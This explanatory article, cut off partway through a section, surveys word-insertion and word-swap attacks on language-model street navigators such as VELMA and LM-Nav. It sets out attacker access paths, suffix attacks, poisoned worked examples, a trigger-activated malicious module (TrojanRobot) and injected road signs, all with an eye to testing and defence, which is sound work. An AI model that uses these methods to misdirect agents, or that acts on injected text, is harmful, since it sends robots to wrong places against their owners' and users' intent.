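# Attacks that insert or swap words in the instructions of language-model navigators

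## How a language model follows directions through street-view images

Vision-and-language navigation is the task of reaching a place by following written directions while looking at the surroundings. Researchers study it indoors in simulated houses and outdoors in street-view imagery, panoramic photographs that a camera car took every few metres along real roads. Since 2022, some systems for this task have relied on a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. The model receives the route directions, called the instruction, and a description of what is nearby, then picks the next move of a robot or vehicle.

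Because the model picks its moves from text, someone who can alter the text may be able to send the agent down the wrong street. Wen, Liang and colleagues (2024) present *How Secure Are Large Language Models (LLMs) for Navigation in Urban Environments?* as the first work to explore this weakness outdoors. An insertion attack adds words to what the model reads, and a swap attack replaces existing words. The first version of the paper tests only a suffix attack, which is an insertion at the end; a later revision adds insertion and swap attacks. They attacked an agent called VELMA, which they chose because it works on real city streets and long routes. How much damage an edited word can do depends a good deal on VELMA's design.

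### The street graph and the five moves

VELMA runs in an environment that *Touchdown* (Chen, Suhr and colleagues, 2018) built from Google Street View images of New York. The environment is a graph with 29,641 nodes, each a 360-degree panorama, and 61,319 edges that join neighbouring panoramas along a street. Every edge has a compass heading. The agent has no map and can stand only at the nodes. Its state is a pair, $s = (v, \alpha)$, where $v$ is its current node and $\alpha$ is the heading it faces.

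The original environment had four moves. Forward took the agent along the edge it faced, left and right turned it on the spot to the next edge on that side, and stop ended the run. After each forward move, the environment also turned the agent to the outgoing edge closest to its heading. This automatic turn caused problems at junctions, since streets seldom meet at right angles. *VELMA* (Schumann, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that arrives at a crossing with a heading of 20 degrees. The street ahead leaves at 345 degrees and the street to the right at 50. The right-hand street is closer by five degrees, so the environment turns the agent to face it. The agent then only has to go forward to make the right turn, and if it also acts on the words "turn right", it leaves the route.

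Schumann and colleagues removed the automatic turn. The agent instead picks its direction relative to all the streets in front of it. At a four-way crossing, right means the right-most street, left means the left-most, and forward means the middle one. They also added a fifth move, turn around, which reverses the heading. Removing the automatic turn matters for testing edited instructions because in the older environment an agent could follow every word correctly and still go wrong at a corner, and a tester could easily blame the edit.

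A run succeeds if the agent stops at the goal node or at one of its immediate neighbours.

### How VELMA turns a view into a move

The language model in VELMA has no vision. Other components turn each view into sentences, and the model reads the sentences.

Before the run starts, a landmark extractor gives a language model (GPT-3 in all the experiments) the instruction and five worked examples, and the model returns a list of landmarks to look for, such as a bench or a bank. An instruction yields 2.7 landmarks on average. Schumann and colleagues checked fifty instructions from each of their two datasets by hand and found the lists nearly free of mistakes, with F1 scores (which penalise both missed and false landmarks) of 96.3 and 99.6 out of 100.

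At each node a landmark scorer then cuts five views out of the panorama: straight ahead, and at 45 and 90 degrees to either side. It passes them to CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, with the caption "picture of" followed by the landmark. Raw CLIP scores run higher for some kinds of landmark than for others, so the scorer compares each score with those that the same landmark gets across roughly 20,000 panoramas from the training area:

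$$z(l, p) = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}(l, p) - \mu_l}{\sigma_l}$$

Here $l$ is the landmark, $p$ the view, and $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ the mean and standard deviation of that landmark's scores. The landmark counts as visible if $z$ exceeds 3.5. Schumann and colleagues set this threshold after looking at a handful of landmarks and chose not to tune it. At 3.0 the scorer mistook an HSBC branch for a Bank of America and a white truck for a yellow one, and at 4.0 it got both right. A threshold of 3.5 probably still allows some false sightings, so the agent's observations can be wrong even when no one has tampered with the text.

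The next step is the verbalizer, a set of templates. It describes a visible landmark with a line such as "There is a bank on your left", and at a node with three or more outgoing streets it adds a line such as "There is a 4-way intersection". It takes the number of streets from the graph, not the picture. If there is neither a junction nor a landmark, it outputs nothing.

The prompt is the whole text that the model reads at one step. At step $t$ it is

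$$x_t = d^a + n + d^b + h_1 + h_2 + \cdots + h_{t-1} + o_t + t$$

where each plus sign joins two strings end to end. The first piece, $d^a$, is the start of the task description: an order to navigate to the described target, and a list of the five moves. Then comes the instruction $n$. The short piece $d^b$ is a heading for the list of steps. Each $h_i$ is the record of one past step: first the observation $o_i$, then the step's number, then the move $a_i$ that the agent made. The string breaks off after the current observation and the number $t$, at the point where the next word should be a move. The model supplies that word:

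$$a_t = \arg\max_{w \in A} P_{LLM}(w \mid x_t)$$

$A$ is the set of five move words, and the agent takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. After each move, the verbalizer describes the new view, and the loop repeats until the chosen move is stop. The output is always one of the five moves, whatever the prompt contains, so an edit does harm only when it makes a wrong move more probable than the right one.

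The instruction stays in the prompt throughout, so on a route of average length, about 40 steps, the model reads an edited word about 40 times. The landmark extractor also processes the instruction. If someone changes a landmark's name before extraction, CLIP looks for a different landmark and the observation lines change too. If they change it afterwards, the observation lines still refer to the old landmark, which the instruction no longer mentions. This is easy to get wrong in a test because Schumann and colleagues ran the extractor once per route and reused the lists in all their experiments. The suffix attack avoids this problem because, in Wen and colleagues' formula, the added words come at the end of $x_t$, after the current observation, and leave everything before them unchanged.

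### One route, step by step

An invented route has three intersections, and its instruction reads: "Walk past the bakery on your left and turn right at the first intersection. Go straight through the next one. At the third, with a church facing you, turn left and stop at the blue awning." The extractor returns a bakery, a church and a blue awning. A successful run looks like this.

| Step | Text that the verbalizer adds | Move |
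|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a bakery on your left. | forward |
| 2 | (nothing) | forward |
| 3 | There is a 4-way intersection. | right |
| 4 | (nothing) | forward |
| 5 | (nothing) | forward |
| 6 | There is a 4-way intersection. | forward |
| 7 | (nothing) | forward |
| 8 | There is a 3-way intersection. There is a church ahead. | left |
| 9 | (nothing) | forward |
| 10 | There is a blue awning on your right. | stop |

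The moves at steps 3 and 8 only turn the agent on the spot, and the forward move after each one takes it out of the junction.

The verbalizer adds the same line at steps 3 and 6, but the correct moves differ. Only the history earlier in the prompt distinguishes the two steps, because step 6 follows a recorded right turn. The prompt doesn't mark how much of the instruction the agent has already followed, so the model has to work that out again at every step by comparing the list of past moves with the instruction.

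Suppose the model picks forward at step 3. The prompt now records a forward move, the agent is on a street that the instruction never describes, and no component detects the error. The first sign of it may be that an expected church doesn't appear. Agents can recover from mistakes. Schumann and colleagues saw GPT-4 walk past a described goal, turn around and go back a few steps. But after an early wrong turn, the later observations usually contain little that would lead the agent back, and real routes are about four times as long as this one.

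### Commands and data in one string

The prompt formula joins the developer's task description, the user's instruction and a report of the surroundings into a single string. Commands have no separate channel, so only wording and position distinguish the parts that call for action from the parts that merely inform. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text where the developer expected harmless data, and the model acts on it as if it were a command. VELMA's observation lines are supposed to be data, but they repeat landmark names from the instruction word for word, so a "landmark" whose name contained an order could reach the model in the same plain text as the developer's task description. Navigation is slightly unusual because the instruction is itself a command that the agent is meant to obey. Someone who can edit the instruction doesn't need to disguise an order as data. The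 added words don't even need to make sense as an order, as long as they shift the probabilities of the five moves.

### LM-Nav: a language model that only lists landmarks

An agent can use a language model and still give it no say over individual turns. Shah, Osiński and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Nav*, built a system for a small wheeled robot in which GPT-3 does a single job, which is to turn the instruction into an ordered list of landmarks. Everything after that happens without it. Someone first drives the robot through the area by hand, and the system links the recorded images into a graph. CLIP estimates how likely each image is to show each landmark. A search algorithm then looks for the walk $\bar v = (v_1, \ldots, v_k)$ through the graph that does best on

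$$P(\text{success} \mid \bar v, \bar \ell) \;\propto\; \prod_{1 \le j < k} \gamma^{D(v_j, v_{j+1})} \; \max_{1 \le t_1 \le \ldots \le t_n \le k} \; \prod_{1 \le i \le n} P(v_{t_i} \mid \ell_i)$$

The first product penalises long walks. $D$ is the estimated number of time steps between two neighbouring nodes, and $\gamma$ is below one. The second product rewards walks that pass the landmarks $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n$ in the right order. A separate navigation model, ViNG, uses the robot's camera images to drive it along the chosen walk and takes no text as input. Shah and colleagues tried the system on 20 instructions, whose routes totalled over 6 kilometres.

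LM-Nav's formula uses only the landmarks and their order. It ignores "left" and "right", so swapping them should not change the walk unless the swap disturbs the landmark extraction. Replacing one shop with another would change the plan, as would any insertion that makes GPT-3 omit or invent a landmark. A suffix tuned to make the model output "left" instead of "right" cannot do so here, because GPT-3 never outputs a turn. However, GPT-3 reads the instruction only once, and a wrong entry in its list affects the entire walk. Results for VELMA therefore do not carry over to LM-Nav, or vice versa. LM-Nav also needs the earlier drive through the area, whereas VELMA can navigate streets it has no record of.

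### Touchdown and Map2Seq

Two collections of human-written instructions supply the routes for VELMA and for the attacks on it. Both use the same panoramas.

Touchdown has 9,326 examples and is named after a teddy bear. Chen and colleagues paid online workers to follow a set route in Street View, hide the bear at the end and write directions to it along the way. The writers could not mention any text visible in the images, including street and shop names, so they described colours, awnings, parked vans and the flow of traffic. Each writer started facing north and had to find the right direction first, so most instructions begin with which way to turn. A second worker then tried to find the bear from the directions alone. If that worker failed, another tried, and if both failed, Chen and colleagues discarded the example. VELMA uses only the navigation part of each example and leaves out the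 search for the bear within the final image.

Map2Seq began as training data for a program that writes directions. In *Generating Landmark Navigation Instructions from Maps as a Graph-to-Text Problem*, Schumann and Riezler (2020) showed writers a route through lower Manhattan on a drawn map without street names and asked them to respond as if a tourist wanted directions in a neighbourhood the writers knew. The writers saw only the map. Other workers then followed the text in Street View and had to stop within 25 metres of the goal, and 88% of the instructions passed, leaving 7,672. Shop names are allowed and common. Every route is the shortest path between its two ends and crosses at least three intersections, and the agent starts out facing the right way.

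| | Touchdown | Map2Seq |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9,326 | 7,672 |
| Average length in tokens (words or pieces of words) | 89.6 | 55.1 |
| What the writer saw | Street View | a map |
| Starting direction | agent must find it | correct |
| Unseen split: training / development / test | 6,770 / 800 / 1,507 | 5,737 / 800 / 800 |

The differences between Touchdown and Map2Seq affect what an edit can do. Editing the opening sentence of a Touchdown instruction can start the agent off in the wrong direction, while Map2Seq instructions have no sentence that sets the starting direction. Map2Seq instructions are also shorter, so one changed word is a larger share of the text. It would therefore be unwise to treat an average over the two datasets as a property of the agent.

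*Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (Schumann and Riezler, 2022) introduced the division that the last row of the table refers to. In earlier work on outdoor routes, agents were trained and tested on the same streets. Schumann and Riezler drew a boundary across lower Manhattan, took the training routes from one side and the development and test routes from the other, and discarded every route that crossed it. "Unseen" therefore means streets the agent has not trained on, though they are in the same borough. The published instructions may still have been in a commercial language model's training data. Because they were concerned about such leakage and about cost, Schumann and colleagues ran the GPT models only on the development routes.

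Schumann and Riezler's own agent, ORAR, a neural network that predates the use of language models for this task, completed 29% of Touchdown test routes in familiar streets and 15% in unseen ones. Without the input that encodes how many streets meet at the current node, it completed only about 4% in unseen streets. VELMA gets the same information in words, from its line about a "4-way intersection". Schumann and colleagues also trained a version of VELMA without the lines that report landmarks seen in the pictures. It completed 37.8% of the Map2Seq development routes, compared with 41.3% for the version with those lines. The 2024 conference version of the paper gives these figures as 35.2% and 38.2%. On Touchdown, removing the landmark lines caused a much larger drop, from 23.4% to 15.0%. At least on Map2Seq, then, most of the agent's success comes from the instruction and the intersection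 lines, so changing a word in the instruction could do a lot of damage.

### Few-shot and fine-tuned versions

VELMA is a loop into which one can plug different language models, and Schumann and colleagues did so in two ways.

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt, in this case two complete routes with the correct moves, and leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. VELMA-GPT-3, VELMA-GPT-4 and VELMA-Mixtral work this way, and Schumann and colleagues also tried smaller models from the OPT, LLaMA and Mistral families. A model can make most decisions correctly and still fail on most long routes. LLaMA-2, for example, made about 58% of the important decisions on Map2Seq correctly but completed only about 3% of the routes.

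Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of the task. VELMA-FT is LLaMA-7b, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on the full text of every training route. It learns only from perfect runs, so its training never shows what happens after it makes a mistake. To address this, VELMA-RBL (for response-based learning) has the agent carry out the model's own moves about half of the time during training. If the run ends at the goal or next to it, those moves count as correct, even where they differ from the reference route. Otherwise, the training procedure works out which move at each step would have led to the goal by the shortest path, and trains the model towards that move. The agent learned to walk past a doubtful stopping point until the landmark that means "too far" appeared, and then turn back.

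VELMA-RBL completes 26% of Touchdown development routes and 45% of those in Map2Seq, compared with 10% and 23% for VELMA-GPT-4. Even without an attack, the best version fails on more than half of its routes. An attacker can inspect LLaMA's weights but not those of GPT-3 or GPT-4.

### Newer agents, 2024 to 2026

VELMA's language models date from 2023 or earlier, and some later agents have dropped the step that turns pictures into sentences. In *FLAME*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tuned a multimodal model, which takes in images as well as text, to work directly from street views. Editing a landmark name in the instruction no longer changes what such an agent observes, because no extractor links the instruction to the camera images. *Mem4Nav* (2025) adds a long- and short-term memory of places for agents in cities.

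In *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?*, Dalal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave multimodal models a destination but no directions and had them navigate the Street View graph in New York, São Paulo, Tokyo and Vienna. Routes are about 2 kilometres long, compared with roughly 350 metres in Touchdown, and average between 44 and 80 decision points depending on the city. Current models did poorly, but they did substantially better when the prompt asked them at each intersection to write down where the destination is, where they think they are, and how to walk there. This prompt has the model write its own route description and then follow it. With no user instruction to edit, an attacker would have to insert misleading words elsewhere, perhaps in the notes that the model carries from one step to the next or in lettering in the images.

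Dalal and colleagues also consider it quite likely that today's models were trained on the older navigation datasets. If so, a high score on Touchdown in 2026 could partly reflect memorization, and editing its instructions may test how firmly a model has memorized a route as well as how it reads the instructions.

Navigation remains unsolved even with better language models. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (September 2026) tested OpenAI's newest flagship model on zero-shot navigation, in which the model gets no task-specific training or solved examples. The paper found a gap between understanding the task and completing it unaided. In one kind of failure, the agent identified that it had not finished a crossing but kept rotating on the spot.

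## Who can change the instruction, and how the attacks are classified

An attacker who wants to change an agent's moves by changing words has to put those words where the model will read them. The attacker could be a stranger who adds a note to a stored route, or an app that assembles the prompt and sends it to the model. The stranger can change a sentence or two before the run begins, while the app can rewrite everything the model reads at every step. Each test measures an agent's resistance to one such attacker, so two test results are comparable only if both testers have described the attacker they assumed.

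### What a tester has to state

A description of an attack should cover the kind of edit, where it occurs in the prompt, the attacker's access to the model, the attacker's aim, and the form of the new text.

Insertions and swaps leave the model with different amounts of information. In an instruction that begins "Walk past the bakery on your left", changing "bakery" to "small bakery" is an insertion, and changing it to "pharmacy" is a swap. An insertion keeps all of the user's words in the prompt, so a model that ignored the addition would still have the full directions. A swap removes some of those words, and if the attacker replaces the only word that identifies a corner, even a perfect reader may be unable to find it. A defence that gets the model to disregard foreign text could therefore work against insertions but not swaps. The tester should also state how many words the attacker may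 change, because without a limit the attacker can write a different route.

An attacker may edit only the instruction or any part of the prompt, including the task description, the record of past steps and the current observation. The prompts for the few-shot versions of VELMA also contain two solved routes, which an attacker could alter. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey of attacks and defences by Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), describes an attack of this type on models that write code for robots. The attacker poisons a few of the worked examples, and the model then writes code with a hidden flaw. In one driving scenario, the instruction is to stop in front of the bus, but the car accelerates if a dog is in view. Checking only the user's instruction would not reveal the attack.

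Access is harder to classify because authors use the same terms differently. Huang and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights and the robot's control interface. A gray-box attacker might know which language model the robot uses but not how its motor controllers or hardware safety filters work. A black-box attacker can only give the robot input from outside, such as voice or text commands. Huang and colleagues consider white-box attacks the least practical, since they typically require an insider or a full leak, but the most useful for finding the worst case.

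Wen and colleagues classify an attack only by which language model they used to make the suffix. The attack is white-box if they used the same model as the agent, and black-box if they used another. Other authors call this kind of black-box attack a transfer attack. The attacker never queries the target and relies on the suffix harming it anyway. They test this because an attacker usually can't know which model a navigation system runs on. *PINA* (2026) describes a different black-box attack on navigation agents, which repeatedly rewrites its text in response to feedback. A transfer attack requires an openly available model to practise on, while a feedback attack requires repeated tries on the target, which its owner may notice.

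Some of the labels in the first version of Wen and colleagues' paper are doubtful, even by their own rule. The paper describes suffixes made on two models, LLaMA and Vicuna, and labels the LLaMA suffixes white-box for four agents: VELMA with LLaMA, VELMA with LLaMA-2, and the two fine-tuned agents, VELMA-FT and VELMA-RBL. But LLaMA-2 was trained separately and has its own weights, and fine-tuning changed the weights of VELMA-FT and VELMA-RBL. If the gradients came from the original LLaMA, as the description suggests, only the attack on VELMA with LLaMA is white-box in the strict sense. That agent completes about 1% of its routes without any attack, so an attack can reduce that figure very little. Vicuna is a fine-tuned LLaMA, so the "black-box" attacks from Vicuna on LLaMA agents are transfers between closely related models. Only the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results show transfer to an unrelated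 model.

The attacker's aim can be any wrong move or a particular one. Let $x'_t$ be the edited prompt at step $t$, $a^*_t$ the correct move and $A$ the set of five moves. An untargeted attack succeeds at that step if

$$\arg\max_{w \in A} P_{LLM}(w \mid x'_t) \neq a^*_t$$

and a targeted attack succeeds if

$$\arg\max_{w \in A} P_{LLM}(w \mid x'_t) = b$$

where $b$ is a wrong move that the attacker chose in advance. Any of four moves satisfies the first condition and only one satisfies the second. Leading an agent to a chosen address takes a whole series of chosen moves, and the attacker has to know the streets. Halting it is much easier, because a single "stop" ends the run. The suffix attack of Wen and colleagues is untargeted. It lowers the chance of a correct prediction and leaves open which wrong move the agent makes.

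Finally, the new text may be readable or a string of meaningless tokens. The first version searches over all possible suffixes, and its formula has no term that rewards readable text. Nonsense at the end of a set of directions would probably alarm anyone who read them, but in many systems nobody reads the assembled prompt. Readable edits are harder to spot. *Semantic Preserving Prompt Hijacking* presents a swap attack that needs no access to the model's weights, though it is not aimed at navigation. The attack masks key units of the text and tries replacements that keep the meaning close to the original while moving the output as far as possible from what the user intended. In more than 2,400 test cases on commercial and open models, it succeeded more often than existing methods under the same limit on how much the meaning could change.

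Rewording an instruction can cause failures even when there is no attacker. Huang and colleagues report that a robot may behave differently when someone asks it to "grab" a ball instead of "pick up" the ball. They also describe Embodied Red Teaming, a method that searches for legitimate phrasings of a task that make a robot fail. An agent that fails after a word swap that leaves the instruction readable may have the same ordinary weakness, so the tester needs to know how often harmless rewording causes failures before blaming an attack.

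### Ways in

| Way in | Text the attacker can reach | Possible edits |
|---|---|---|
| Person who gives the directions | The instruction | Any |
| Stored route text, with editing rights | The instruction | Any |
| Stored route text, with a field for notes | A fixed spot in or after the instruction | Insertion only |
| Software between user and model | The whole prompt, at every step | Any |
| Intercepted traffic to a remote model | The whole prompt, at every step | Any |
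| Text picked up by sensors | New observations | Insertion only |

Word-level attacks are rather pointless for the person who gives the directions, because that person can write anything. Someone who wants to misdirect a robot can describe the wrong route, and an agent that follows it is working correctly. A word-level attack makes more sense when someone else can change an honest user's text before it reaches the agent. The one exception is that an honest user could carry out an insertion attack if an attacker persuaded them to paste a string into the directions, perhaps by advertising it as a phrase that makes the agent more reliable.

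Stored text might be directions that an office building publishes for delivery robots, or a route that users of a map service share. The attacker edits it once, before the run, and can't influence the run after that. The edit has to work in prompts that the attacker can't see, because they will include observations and moves from a run that hasn't started. If other people use the same directions, the edit has to look normal to them, which favours readable words.

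An attacker could supply one of the software components between the user and the model, such as speech recognition, translation, or the code that builds the prompt. Huang and colleagues describe TrojanRobot, an attack in which someone adds a malicious vision-language model, which processes both images and text, between a robot's planning and perception modules. The added model works normally until the camera shows a trigger object, such as a yellow CD or a blue cube, and then it alters the user's task instructions. Because the robot's own language model is unchanged, testing that model alone would miss the problem, as would testing the complete robot in a room without the trigger.

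An attacker on the network can do much the same if the robot relies on a language model in the cloud. Huang and colleagues review an attack on vacuum robots by Shaikh, Varol and Virkki, in which the attacker intercepts traffic in both directions. The attacker can change the requests, which alters what the model reads, or change the replies, which alters what the robot does regardless of the model's output. An order to stop cleaning can then arrive as an order to continue. This weakens intercepted traffic as a justification for word-level tests, because VELMA's reply is a single move, and an attacker who can replace "left" with "right" in the reply doesn't need to search for a suffix. The search is worthwhile only if the attacker can change requests but not replies, or wants the logs to record the wrong move as the model's own output. The same applies to malicious software that handles both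 the prompt and the reply.

An attacker can add text through sensors without touching any software. CHAI, an attack described in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026), places deceptive instructions, such as misleading signs, in a camera's view. Its targets include agents for emergency drone landing, autonomous driving and aerial object tracking, all of which use models that interpret images and language together. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) studies injections through several sensor channels of a robot built on ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, with 100 runs per variant on five language models. Huang and colleagues add false voice commands and insert fake obstacles into data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

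None of these sensor attacks can replace a word of the user's instruction. The closest equivalent is to cover a landmark or put up a misleading one, which changes the next observation before it enters the prompt. VELMA's fixed observation templates limit sensor attacks further, since text on a roadside sign can't enter the prompt. At most, the sign might cause CLIP to report a listed landmark that isn't there. Agents that take street images directly don't have these templates, so they may not share VELMA's resistance to signs.

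### Prompt injection or disturbed prediction

Authors disagree about whether edits like those of Wen and colleagues count as prompt injection. Liu, Jia and colleagues, in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, a paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, give a strict definition. They describe an application as a combination of an instruction prompt, which states the target task, and data to process. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker modifies the data so that the application carries out an injected task instead of the target task. In simplified notation,

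$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x, s_e, x_e)$$

where $x$ is the original data, $s_e$ and $x_e$ are the instruction and data of the injected task, $\mathcal{A}$ is the method of combining them and $\tilde{x}$ is the text that the application receives. For example, an email that someone wants summarised might contain an order to do something else.

The suffix attack doesn't fit this definition because it has no $s_e$. It gives the agent no second task to carry out and only lowers the probability of the correct move. The attacker also adds the suffix to the instruction or the whole prompt, whereas the definition concerns changes to data. In older machine-learning security terms, the attack is an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input that makes a model predict wrongly.

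Huang and colleagues define prompt injection much more broadly, as malicious input that makes a model depart from its intended objectives and perform unauthorized or harmful tasks. Their list of techniques includes rephrasing, replacing words with synonyms and adding confusing extensions, so insertion and swap attacks would qualify. *PINA* also describes prompt injection broadly, as attacks that make a navigation agent deviate from its goal and fail its mission.

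The survey isn't consistent about suffixes, however. It discusses two attacks with optimised suffixes under jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safety rules so that it does something forbidden. POEX fits that description because it adds a suffix to a harmful command. The other attack, behind a dataset for testing robots' decisions called EIRAD, includes untargeted suffixes that only need to cause a wrong decision. "Jailbreak" would be a poor name for an attack on VELMA, which has no refusal to overcome because left, right and stop are all permitted moves. Huang and colleagues also explain that suffixes made for chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist. VELMA lacks this protection because its output is always a valid move.

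The name affects which defence people choose and what they count as success. Separating trusted commands from untrusted data is a natural defence against the email example, but it does nothing about a swapped word inside the trusted instruction. A filter that looks for competing orders will find none in a meaningless suffix. Under the strict definition, an attack succeeds only if the agent performs the injected task, while under the broad one the agent getting lost may be enough, so two studies could both report a "prompt injection success rate" but count different events.

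The categories also overlap. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) demonstrates an attack that places an optimised trigger on a web page to manipulate the actions of an agent operating the browser. The trigger comes from research on adversarial perturbations, but it arrives in data, as an injection does. It is therefore clearer to report separately where the text enters and whether it contains an order. Strict prompt injection always has a specific aim, because someone has to choose the injected task, whereas a perturbation may be meant to cause any wrong move.

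### Where the suffix goes in the first version

The first version of the paper by Wen and colleagues gives two answers to the question of where the suffix goes. In the formulas for the attack and the defence, the suffix $\bar{x}$ follows the complete prompt $x_t$. Yet the conclusion describes appending suffixes to the initial navigation instructions, and so do the accounts of the GPT-3 experiment and the defence experiments. Written out for VELMA, that would be

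$$x'_t = d^a + (n \oplus \bar{x}) + d^b + h_1 + \cdots + h_{t-1} + o_t + t$$

For LM-Nav, too, they append the suffix to the textual instructions.

The two placements require attackers with different access. To put the suffix at the end of the complete prompt, directly before the word the model is about to produce, an attacker must control the software or the network traffic at each decision. The suffix doesn't enter VELMA's record of past steps, so the attacker would have to add it again at every step, but could read each prompt and fit a new suffix to it. If the suffix is part of the instruction, anyone with access to the stored directions could add it once. It would then stay in the prompt for the whole run, but the same string would have to work at every step.

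The distance between the suffix and the next move also depends on where the suffix is placed. When it is in the instruction, the entire history lies between them and grows with each step. *PINA* lists this among the main difficulties of attacking navigation agents, because a long history can dilute or override injected text. A large effect for a suffix at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't show that the same suffix would work in the instruction. A replication should test both placements and report the results separately.

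### One abbreviation for two attacks

In the first version of the paper, which Wen and colleagues submitted on 14 February 2024, NPS stands for Navigational Prompt Suffix, an attack that only adds words. In the later revision, which has the same title, NPS stands for Navigational Prompt Swap, an attack that replaces words, and the insertion attack is called Navigational Prompt Insert (NPI). A citation that gives an "NPS" result without the version number could refer to either the Suffix or the Swap attack.

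The search procedure adds to the confusion because the suffix attack also swaps tokens. To build a suffix, the first version starts from a set of added tokens and replaces them one at a time with better ones. It replaces only the attacker's tokens and leaves the user's words unchanged. It is safest to write "suffix attack" and "swap attack" in full, and to check which version a table headed "NPS" comes from before reading it.

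### The attacks side by side

In the table, "not fixed" means that the attack's definition leaves the choice open, so a tester has to supply it.

| Attack | Edit | Place | Access | Aim | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack, first version of Wen and colleagues | Suffix | Instruction or whole prompt | White-box and transfer | Any wrong move | No readability requirement |
| Insertion attack (NPI), revised version | Insertion | Navigational prompt | White-box and transfer | Any wrong move | Not fixed |
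| Swap attack (NPS), revised version | Swap | Navigational prompt | White-box and transfer | Any wrong move | Not fixed |
| *PINA* | Insertion | Prompt with a long history | Black-box, with feedback | Mission failure | Repeatedly rewritten prompts |
| CHAI, in Schneier on Security | Insertion | Camera view | Through sensors | A planted command | Readable signs |
| Suffixes behind EIRAD, in Huang and colleagues | Suffix | End of the prompt | Gradients | Any wrong decision or a chosen one | Optimised tokens |
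| TrojanRobot, in Huang and colleagues | Alters the instruction | Between user and planner | Supplier of a module | Chosen behaviour | Not fixed |
| *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* | Insertion | Web page | Gradients | A chosen action | Optimised trigger |
| *Semantic Preserving Prompt Hijacking* | Swap | User's text | Black-box | Output far from the user's intent | Readable, similar meaning |

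## Telling a misleading edit from a changed instruction

A swap attack can change the route an instruction describes. If someone replaces "right" with "left" and the agent turns left, the agent has followed the instruction it received, as a human courier would have. The robot still ends up in the wrong place, and its owner has a security problem because an outsider could edit the instruction. But a tester who scores the run against the original route wrongly counts the left turn as a weakness in the model.

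Write $a^*(n)$ for the correct move at some corner under the instruction $n$, $n'$ for the edited instruction, and $\hat a(n')$ for the move that the agent makes after reading it. Scoring against the old route counts a failure when

$$\hat a(n') \neq a^*(n)$$

but the agent has made a mistake in following the text only when

$$\hat a(n') \neq a^*(n')$$

The two conditions can disagree only if the edit changes the instruction's meaning, which for navigation means changing the correct move at one or more corners. In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues define the attack's loss by the probability of the original correct move. That works for a suffix with no bearing on the route. If the same measure were applied to word swaps, replacing "right" with "left" would count as a highly successful attack.

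Scoring against the original route can also make an agent that follows instructions poorly look secure. Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, swapped every "left" and "right" in the instructions of R2R, an indoor dataset, and kept the original goals. Two of their three agents, VLN-BERT and AirBert, compare whole candidate paths with the instruction and pick the best match. Their success rates barely changed (55.9% to 56.1% and 66.5% to 66.0%, respectively). The third, Recurrent-VLN-BERT, chooses one step at a time, and its rate fell from 62.8% to 46.7%. A security test scored this way would have rated the two agents that ignored the turn words as robust and the one that used them as vulnerable.

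### Three edits of one sentence

The invented route with the bakery begins, "Walk past the bakery on your left and turn right at the first intersection." The agent has reached that intersection.

| Edit | Edited sentence | Correct move | If the agent turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap that changes the route | Walk past the bakery on your left and turn left at the first intersection. | left | It followed the text |
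| Swap of a landmark for a synonym | Walk past the bakeshop on your left and turn right at the first intersection. | right | It made a mistake |
| Insertion with no route information | Walk past the bakery, which opens at seven, on your left and turn right at the first intersection. | right | It made a mistake |

Many real edits are harder to classify. Changing "on your left" to "on your right" makes the bakery sentence false, but most people would probably notice the bakery on the other side and still turn right at the corner. The same swap can reverse the whole route if it is made in the opening sentence of a Touchdown instruction. Schumann and Riezler quote an opening that tells the reader to turn around until some scaffolding is on the right. If it said "left", the reader would set off in the opposite direction.

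Some edits leave the agent no correct move. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) deliberately made such edits for models that control robot arms, replacing each noun with an object that was not in the scene so that the robot could not carry out the task. If a street instruction mentions a fountain that doesn't exist and the agent still reaches the original goal, it may have recovered sensibly or it may never have used the landmark. Testers should report these edits separately.

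Wulff and Cangelosi also replaced words with more general ones, such as "apple" with "fruit". In directions, replacing "bakery" with "shop" is confusing only if there are several shops before the corner. Whether an edit preserves the route can therefore depend on the street as well as the words.

### Having people check the edited text

The most direct check is to have people follow the edited instruction through the same panoramas, without showing them the route. Touchdown and Map2Seq both checked their instructions this way during collection, so the procedure already exists, but an edited instruction needs its own check. Different people should follow the edited and unedited versions, since anyone who has already followed the route knows where it goes.

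If people following the edited text reach the old goal as often as people following the original, the edit has preserved the route. If they mostly agree on a different route, the edit has changed the instruction, and their route should become the reference for scoring the agent. If they scatter, the text no longer determines a route. The comparison with the original is needed because people sometimes get lost even with unedited text. *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2021) gives human success as 92% on Touchdown and 86% on R2R. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 routes in each group, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 20% risk of a miss.

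A cheaper method is to have annotators read each version, without knowing which is the original, and write down the move it calls for at every intersection. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, checked by hand that each sentence they added to a maths problem was acceptable English and left the answer unchanged. Annotators can check edits to turn words from the text alone, but for edits to landmarks they also need the street images to tell whether "shop" still identifies a single building.

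A meaningless suffix should easily pass either check because people would ignore it, so the validity problem is much more serious for swap attacks than for the suffix attack.

### The limits of similarity scores

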